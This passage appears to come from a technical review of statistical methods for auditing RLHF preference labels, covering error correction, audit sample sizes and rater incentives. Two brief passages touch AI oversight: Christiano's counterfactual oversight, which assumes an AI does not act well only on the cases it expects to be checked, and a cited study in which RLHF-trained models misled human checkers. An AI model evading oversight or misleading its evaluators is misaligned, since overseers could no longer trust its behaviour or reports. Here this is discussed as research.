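Statisticians call this double sampling. By 1970 they had worked out the theory for two measuring devices, one accurate but expensive and the other cheap but prone to error. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a version in which a machine-learning model makes the error-prone measurements. They point out that for averages it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey research. The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model's measurements are, so hurried human labels can take their place. It requires the audited labels to be a random sample, or a weighted one.

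The interval combines the uncertainty of the correction with that of the quick labels:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-q}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_q}{M}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1436}{400}+\frac{0.24}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.037$$

The new model's share of wins is therefore 52%, plus or minus 3.7 points. That range includes 50%, so the developer can no longer claim that the new model is better. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 audits, so another 100,000 quick labels would barely narrow the range.

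The quick labels still make the estimate more precise. If the developer used only the 400 audited labels, the interval would be 4.9 points either way, and narrowing it to 3.7 would take about 690 audits. This benefit disappears if the quick labels are too inaccurate. In a close contest where reversals are equally common in both directions, the corrected estimate becomes less precise than the audits alone once auditors reverse more than about a quarter of the labels.

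*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, λ, that controls how much the quick labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average, which in the notation of the example is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\bar q+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\lambda q_j)$$

A λ of 1 gives the correction above, and a λ of 0 ignores the quick labels. Any λ fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, even if the quick labels are biased, so the developer can choose the one that gives the narrowest interval. In the example, the best λ is about 0.72, which reduces the margin from 3.7 points to 3.5.

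*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many audits to run, and warns that people who treat predictions as gold labels will collect too little data. If the new model wins 52% of the time, the developer would need close to 3,000 audits for an 80% chance of confirming its lead. Those audits would take more than a third as many hours as the raters spent on the original labels, which may not be worthwhile for so small a lead.

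Researchers already use such corrections when an AI model does the quick judging. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini judge answers from Chatbot Arena and corrected its verdicts using human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons. The uncorrected verdicts could put models in the wrong order, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the human one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested similar methods on votes from the same site, also with a 10% sample. Both papers treat visitors' votes as the truth, so the correction will reproduce any mistakes visitors made because they didn't check the facts.

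### Rare failures

An audit that estimates the overall error rate well can easily miss a rare and serious kind of error. If a share r of the labels has some fault, the chance that n random audits include at least one is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Suppose raters sometimes prefer an answer with a dangerous medication dose. If this affects 0.5% of the labels, auditors who check 400 randomly chosen labels have an 87% chance of finding at least one case. At 0.1%, the chance is only 33%, even though the pool contains 100 such labels. Both figures assume that auditors recognise every case they see.

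Finding no cases is therefore weak reassurance. After 400 audits without one, the rate could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence, or 750 labels in the pool. The developer would need about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.1% of labels.

Oversampling can help a developer who knows which topics contain most of the dangerous cases. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 labels concern medical advice, and 80 of the 100 dangerous cases are among them. A simple random sample of 400 would include about eight medical labels. If the developer audits 100 medical labels and 300 others, the chance of finding at least one dangerous case rises to 98%, and the developer can still estimate the overall error rate to within about four percentage points. But if most of the dangerous cases are in conversations about cooking or sport, this plan is slightly worse than a simple random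 sample.

### Published audits of preference data

Several research groups have asked experts to judge samples of comparisons that the crowd had already voted on. For *Chatbot Arena*, two graduate students judged 160 randomly selected comparisons without seeing the votes, and checked facts with a search engine. *VisionArena* (2024) did something similar for conversations about images, and *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) for animations of moving figures. The table shows how often the experts disagreed with the crowd and with each other.

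| Audit | Comparisons | Experts disagreed with crowd | Experts disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | 160 | 17–27% | 10–21% |
| *VisionArena*, ties excluded | 100 | 28% | 23% |
| *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* | 150 | 11–16% | 4–5% |

With so few comparisons, the figures in the third column are uncertain by roughly five to ten points. They also overstate the crowd's mistakes, because a disagreement with one expert isn't necessarily an error. *Chatbot Arena* reports that most disagreements between experts were on prompts with no single right answer. It attributes the crowd's additional disagreement with experts, about five to ten points, mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts spent only three to five minutes on each comparison, so a deeper audit might have found more mistakes.

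Checking the facts changed the overall win rates as well as individual labels. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of its comparisons with the weaker Llama-2-13B when the crowd judged them, and 89.4% and 86.9% when the two experts did. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76.3% with the crowd and 82.5% and 89.4% with the experts. Random mistakes alone could explain much of this difference, since they pull every win rate towards 50%. If a model's answer were better 88% of the time and 9% of the votes were flipped at random, it would win about 81% of comparisons.

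Surge AI, a company that sells rating data, disagreed with 52% of 500 votes from the same website, now called LMArena. Votes cast by coin flip would do about as well if there were no ties, so this result is hard to reconcile with the earlier audit's much better one. Newer models may be harder to tell apart, but the company doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or whether the judges could see the original choice. Unless the sample was random and the judging blind, the 52% isn't an estimate of the website's error rate.

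The choice of auditors matters too. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the items. On the 2,885 items where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, that share ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for ties. A developer should therefore decide what counts as a reversal before the audit begins.

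The reversals in MultiPref largely cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying on this, because switching groups typically moved a model's share of wins by about two points. He estimates that the same shifts would change at least one model's rank in 86% of ten-model leaderboards.

Audits of HH-RLHF have relied mostly on AI models. The 14.9% error rate that Song and colleagues report for random training records is based on one model's judgments. On the dataset's test comparisons, that model confirmed 191 errors, but at least one of two other models agreed on only 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and then reversed the 25% that the model disagreed with. Training on the changed labels gave better results, which suggests that the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced.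 Neither study had people judge a random sample again, so the dataset's error rate remains uncertain.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, themselves read a random sample of about 4,200 of the 42,000 responses that raters had preferred as more harmless, and judged whether each was acceptable in its own right. They found that only 11.8% were acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful. Many of these labels may still be correct, since the rejected response could have been worse. An auditor who only judges which response is better would uphold them, so the audit form should also include a question on whether either response is good enough to learn from.

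## Using audit results to correct labels and change incentives

A developer can use a deep audit to correct its training data and give raters a reason to check more. In the previous section's example, auditors reversed 60 of 400 labels drawn at random from a pool of 100,000. The estimated label error rate was 15% overall, 35% for the longest fifth of the items and 10% for the rest.

### Replacing or reweighting audited labels

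The simplest repair is to replace the 60 wrong labels the audit found before training the reward model, but this would hardly change the model. The pool contains about 15,000 wrong labels, so the error rate would fall only from 15% to 14.94%.

Giving the audited labels more weight has a larger effect. If each one counts ten times, wrong labels make up 14.4% of the total weight. If each counts 249 times, the 400 audited labels weigh as much as all the others together, and the wrong share falls to 7.5%. But training would then depend heavily on those 400 items. By a standard formula for weighted samples, this would leave the pool with only as much information as about 1,600 equally weighted labels. The reward model might also memorise the audited items instead of learning what the auditors noticed.

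The audit is more useful for deciding which other labels to recheck. About 7,000 of the 15,000 wrong labels are on the longest 20,000 items, so the developer could have raters judge all 20,000 again with more time. At 30 minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, compared with 16,700 for labeling the original pool. The developer should also keep some audited labels out of training, because it can't fairly test a reward model on the model's own training labels.

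### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Another method leaves the labels alone and changes the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, combine the loss on each label with the loss on the opposite label:

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

They developed it for Direct Preference Optimization, but it also works for training a reward model. With an ε of 0.15, the label gets a weight of 1.21 and the reversed label gets −0.21. Suppose the reward model scores the better response one point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one, while the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.53. If 85% of the labels are correct, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss would if every label were correct.

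Random label errors shrink the gap between two responses' scores, and the correction is meant to undo this. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the distortion in predicted preferences grows in proportion to the error rate. If careful raters would prefer a response 90% of the time and 15% of labels flip at random, ordinary training produces a predicted preference of 78%. In a reward model, the gap between the two scores would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.3. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the better response would then count for less against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

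Training with the correction requires more labels as ε approaches 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many as training on error-free data.

| Error rate (ε) | Weight on the label | Weight on the reversed label | Labels needed, relative to error-free data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 0.15 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 2 times |
| 0.35 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 11 times |
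| 0.42 | 3.63 | −2.63 | 39 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

The large weights also magnify random differences between batches of labels. At an error rate of 50%, the labels are random, the formula divides by zero, and no correction can work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the correction is mild. But the 15-minute rater in the earlier worked example gets 42% of the labels wrong even without a bias towards the flawed response.

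A high error rate is also hard to measure precisely enough to correct the labels. If 400 audits give an estimate of 45% for ε, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to almost 50%, and the right weight on the label could be anywhere from 3 to more than 200.

### Tests of the correction

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on a small language model whose task was to complete film reviews positively. To get 10,000 training pairs with known answers, they used a separate sentiment model to label the better review in each pair. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average score of the finished reviews, where 1 is the most positive.

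| Training method | Error-free labels | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, label smoothing | Flipped labels, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which stops the model from becoming too confident in any one label. It helped the reward model but not the direct method.

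The researchers also trained two models on Anthropic's dialogue data, assuming an error rate of 10%. They measured how much training raised each model's win rate against the responses that raters had preferred. The larger model, Llama-2-7B, improved by 51% with the corrected loss and 46% with the ordinary one. The smaller model improved by 24% and 22%, respectively.

The film review test shows that the formula works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers introduced the kind of error it is designed to remove. The dialogue results are closer to practice, but the gains are smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest choosing ε by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best. If hurried raters supply the labels for that comparison, their mistakes will affect the choice, whereas a deep audit provides an independent estimate of ε.

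### Why one average error rate is not enough

Raters' mistakes are not spread evenly. If the error rate for some group of items is e, but the developer corrects with the average ε, training treats this share of the group's labels as wrong:

$$\frac{e-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the longest items, e is 0.35 and ε is 0.15, so the share falls only from 35% to 29%. For the other items it becomes −7%, so the correction is too strong and pushes the reward model towards overconfidence. The developer can avoid both problems by using separate rates for the two groups, which gives weights of 2.17 and −1.17 for the longest items and 1.13 and −0.13 for the others.

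Correcting labels with an average error rate can also make a bias worse. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a polished false claim, and raters get 60% of those wrong but only 10% of the rest. The average is again 15%. On the polished pairs, the correction has the same effect as raising the share of labels that favor the false claim from 60% to 64%, because the formula increases the majority response's share. The reward model would then learn to prefer the false claim more strongly than it would without the correction. To prevent this, the developer has to identify such pairs and estimate their error rate separately, and can start with auditors' notes on why they reversed each label.

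### What it takes to deter skimming

Suppose a rater earns $5 for a 15-minute item and needs five minutes to read it. Skipping all the checks saves ten minutes, worth $3.33 at $20 an hour. The developer audits 2% of the labels, and an audit exposes skimming half the time, so a rater who skims an item has a 1% chance of exposure. Skimming pays unless exposure costs the rater at least

$$\frac{g}{a\,d}=\frac{\$3.33}{0.02\times 0.5}\approx \$333$$

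where g is the value of the time saved, a is the share of labels the developer audits, and d is the chance that an audit exposes skimming.

Withholding pay for the item is too small a penalty, because a 1% chance of losing $5 costs the rater five cents on average. Even if the developer audited every label, the rater would lose an average of $2.50, still less than the $3.33 saved.

Dismissal can be a large enough penalty. At $20 an hour, $333 is about 17 hours of pay, so a rater who expects months of work would lose far more than that, but one who expects the project to end tomorrow would lose less.

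Auditing 10% of the labels would reduce the loss needed to deter skimming to $67. But if a deep audit takes two hours at $50 an hour, auditing 10% adds an average of $10 per item, twice what the rater earns. Making audits better at exposing skimming is cheaper. If raters had to list the sources they opened, and audits then exposed skimming 90% of the time, the loss needed at a 2% audit rate would fall from $333 to $185.

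The developer could also pay a bonus to raters who complete a long run of items without an audit catching them. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes checking every item pay as well as skimming every item.

| Items covered by one bonus | Chance of skimming them all unexposed | Smallest bonus | Bonus per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $333 | $333 |
| 100 | 37% | $526 | $5.26 |
| 500 | 0.7% | $1,678 | $3.36 |

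Longer records are much cheaper per item because a rater who keeps skimming is very unlikely to collect the bonus. The cost can't fall below $3.33, the value of the time that careful raters give up. Raters who find out halfway through that they have lost the bonus have no reason to keep checking, so the developer should announce the results only at the end.

### Honest mistakes

These calculations assume that auditors can tell skimming from an honest mistake, but often they can see only that a label is wrong. In the 15-minute example with one error per pair, a careful rater is wrong 42% of the time and a rater who guesses is wrong 50% of the time. If the developer penalised every wrong label that auditors found, the penalty would have to be about $2,080 to make checking worthwhile. Careful raters would then lose an average of $17.50 on each $5 item. The developer would have to allow more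 time before it could fairly penalise raters for wrong labels.

Even auditors who look for evidence of skimming will sometimes accuse a careful rater. If this happens in 5% of a careful rater's audits, the rater has a 64% chance of at least one accusation in 20 audits. If the developer acts only after five accusations in 20 audits, it penalises 0.3% of careful raters and 99% of those who skim everything. But a rater who skims half the items still has about a one in three chance of avoiding a penalty.

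Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse paying raters by audit results with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer can't observe how hard someone works. Raters in the model choose how often to judge an item carefully rather than pick a response at random. If the contract pays a fixed bonus for passing an audit, auditing more labels makes the result more predictable, so raters can safely reduce their effort to just above what passing requires. Payment that rises steadily with the audit score works better. If the developer's loss from not observing effort follows the rates they derive, going from 100 audited labels to 400 cuts that loss to about a quarter of its original size with rising payment, but only to about 44% with a fixed bonus.

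Liu and colleagues also calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell whether a rater is careful. In three of four preference datasets, the expert would need 100 to 500 labels per rater, even knowing exactly how often people in general would prefer each response. Most of the comparisons were close calls, so a disagreement with the expert was weak evidence of carelessness. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly assessment could mean inspecting several hundred. Having experts do the rating instead might take little more work, but the developer would then have to assess the experts.

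One proposal is to show raters some items twice and measure how often they repeat their choice. Suppose a fully careful rater repeats 95% of their choices. A rater who picks at random on a fifth of the items, and is careful on the rest, would repeat 86%. This test doesn't penalise unusual tastes or require an expert. But it can't detect a rater who always chooses the longer response, because that rater will be perfectly consistent without checking any facts.

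### Gold questions

Gold questions can be much cheaper than deep audits because the developer can reuse them. If one $100 audit establishes the answer to an item and 100 raters then judge it, each test costs $6, of which $1 is for the audit and $5 is for the rating. The developer could then use gold questions for a tenth of each rater's queue at a cost of about 60 cents per item in the queue. If a gold question exposes skimming half the time, the loss needed to deter skimming is again $67.

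Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions must look like ordinary items and have answers that are known with certainty. They suggest selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then having experts filter them. In most of the six datasets they examined, a reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

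One study tested two kinds of check questions on 90 online raters. Some were gold questions, which have known answers and looked like ordinary items, and others openly told the rater which option to choose. Raters who passed all the gold questions were more accurate on the remaining items than those who failed any, and this gap was larger than the one for the open instructions. The gold questions were therefore better at identifying careful raters, but the comparison doesn't establish that they made anyone more careful.

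Selecting gold questions by the reward model's confidence also has a drawback when the developer wants raters to verify facts. The model is often confident because one response is obviously better, so a rater can pass after a quick read. The selection will probably leave out convincing false claims, or include them with the wrong answer if the reward model learned from raters who missed them. Pairs on which a deep audit overturned the quick label make better gold questions, because a rater can't pass by relying on a first impression. The developer would need a steady supply of these pairs. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens up to a hundred gold questions, because raters can work around a smaller set.

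### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their answers match those of other raters, so it needs no gold labels. More sophisticated versions adjust for chance agreement. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures such a scheme by comparing it with ordinary spot-checking, on a scale from 0 (no better than paying at random) to 1 (as good as checking every task against the truth). A scheme with a high score could save a lot of money when experts cost far more than ordinary raters.

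Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown are more pessimistic about combining the two methods. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares using only spot-checks against the truth with using spot-checks and also paying raters based on their peers' answers. For every general-purpose peer scheme they examined, the combination needed at least as many spot-checks as using spot-checks alone. This is because spot-checks alone only have to make honest work the best choice for each rater, whatever the others do, while peer payment also has to make honest work more attractive than a shortcut that all the raters could take together.

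When raters are paid for agreeing on preferences, they can easily find a shortcut. If they all choose the longer or more confident response, they will agree almost perfectly without communicating. A rater who finds an error and votes against the others then loses money, as with reviews that reward agreement. Paying for agreement therefore seems a poor way to catch errors that few people find, though it may work for questions that most raters can answer at a glance.

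### Judging a few random cases thoroughly

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed relying on rare but careful human judgments. Whenever an AI system needs human feedback, it first decides at random whether to consult a person, with a small chance, such as 0.001%, of doing so. In every case, the system predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. Because the person judges so few cases, they can spend hours on each one, and they may answer long after the system has acted.

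In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, published on Arbital, Christiano compares counterfactual oversight with ordinary machine learning. A developer would label a random subset of cases after the system handles them, then keep training on those labels. If the system can't predict which cases a person will judge, it can't behave well only on those, so good average behaviour on the judged cases is evidence of good behaviour on the rest.

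The proposal assumes that the system predicts human judgments well, since people evaluate almost none of its decisions directly, and that it cooperates with the oversight instead of trying to avoid it. The people who judge the cases also need regular practice, although Christiano thinks one person could oversee many systems at once.

Random checks are also better suited to errors that do little harm individually, such as a wrong film date, than to errors like a dangerous medication dose. *Low-stakes alignment* describes a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much, so a developer has time to collect more data and retrain before the harm adds up.

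If the developer spent the whole rating budget this way, the 16,700 hours used for 100,000 quick labels would produce only 8,350 two-hour judgments. By Chowdhury and colleagues' rule, 100,000 labels with a random error rate of 15% are as useful as about 49,000 error-free ones, so the quick labels are the better choice. Assuming the slow judgments contain no mistakes, the two options are equally useful when the quick labels' error rate is about 36%. At 42%, the quick labels are only as useful as about 2,600 error-free ones. The slow judgments are also better when raters share a bias, because collecting more quick labels can't remove it.

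In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano also considers choosing the most informative cases instead of random ones. This could teach the system more per judgment, but a developer who stops sampling at random loses the assurance that the unchecked cases are similar to the checked ones. The developer could divide the judgments between the two methods.

### Mistaken auditors and outdated audits

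Every use of audits described here depends on the auditors being right. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled just as raters can, and more effort may not prevent this. The programmers in their study spent slightly longer checking programs from the model after RLHF than before it (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) but made more mistakes. A two-hour audit allows much more thorough tests. But if auditors accept the same false claim as the raters, the measured error rate will be too low and the corrected loss will leave the mistake in place. A gold question with that wrong answer would also penalise any rater who found the error. Developers can test their auditors with planted errors, which they can identify without relying on anyone's judgment.

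Measured error rates and gold questions can also become outdated as training changes the model's responses. Suppose raters' error rate on long items rises from 35% to 45% because the newer model makes more convincing mistakes. A developer who still corrects for 35% would underestimate how many of those labels are wrong.

Some training methods leave very little time between audits. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates both the reward model and the language model as new preference labels arrive, instead of collecting a fixed dataset first. To keep up, a developer could audit a few random labels every day. Twenty two-hour audits a day would occupy five full-time auditors, and another 400 audits would take them 20 working days. By then, many of the audited responses would be from earlier versions of the model.
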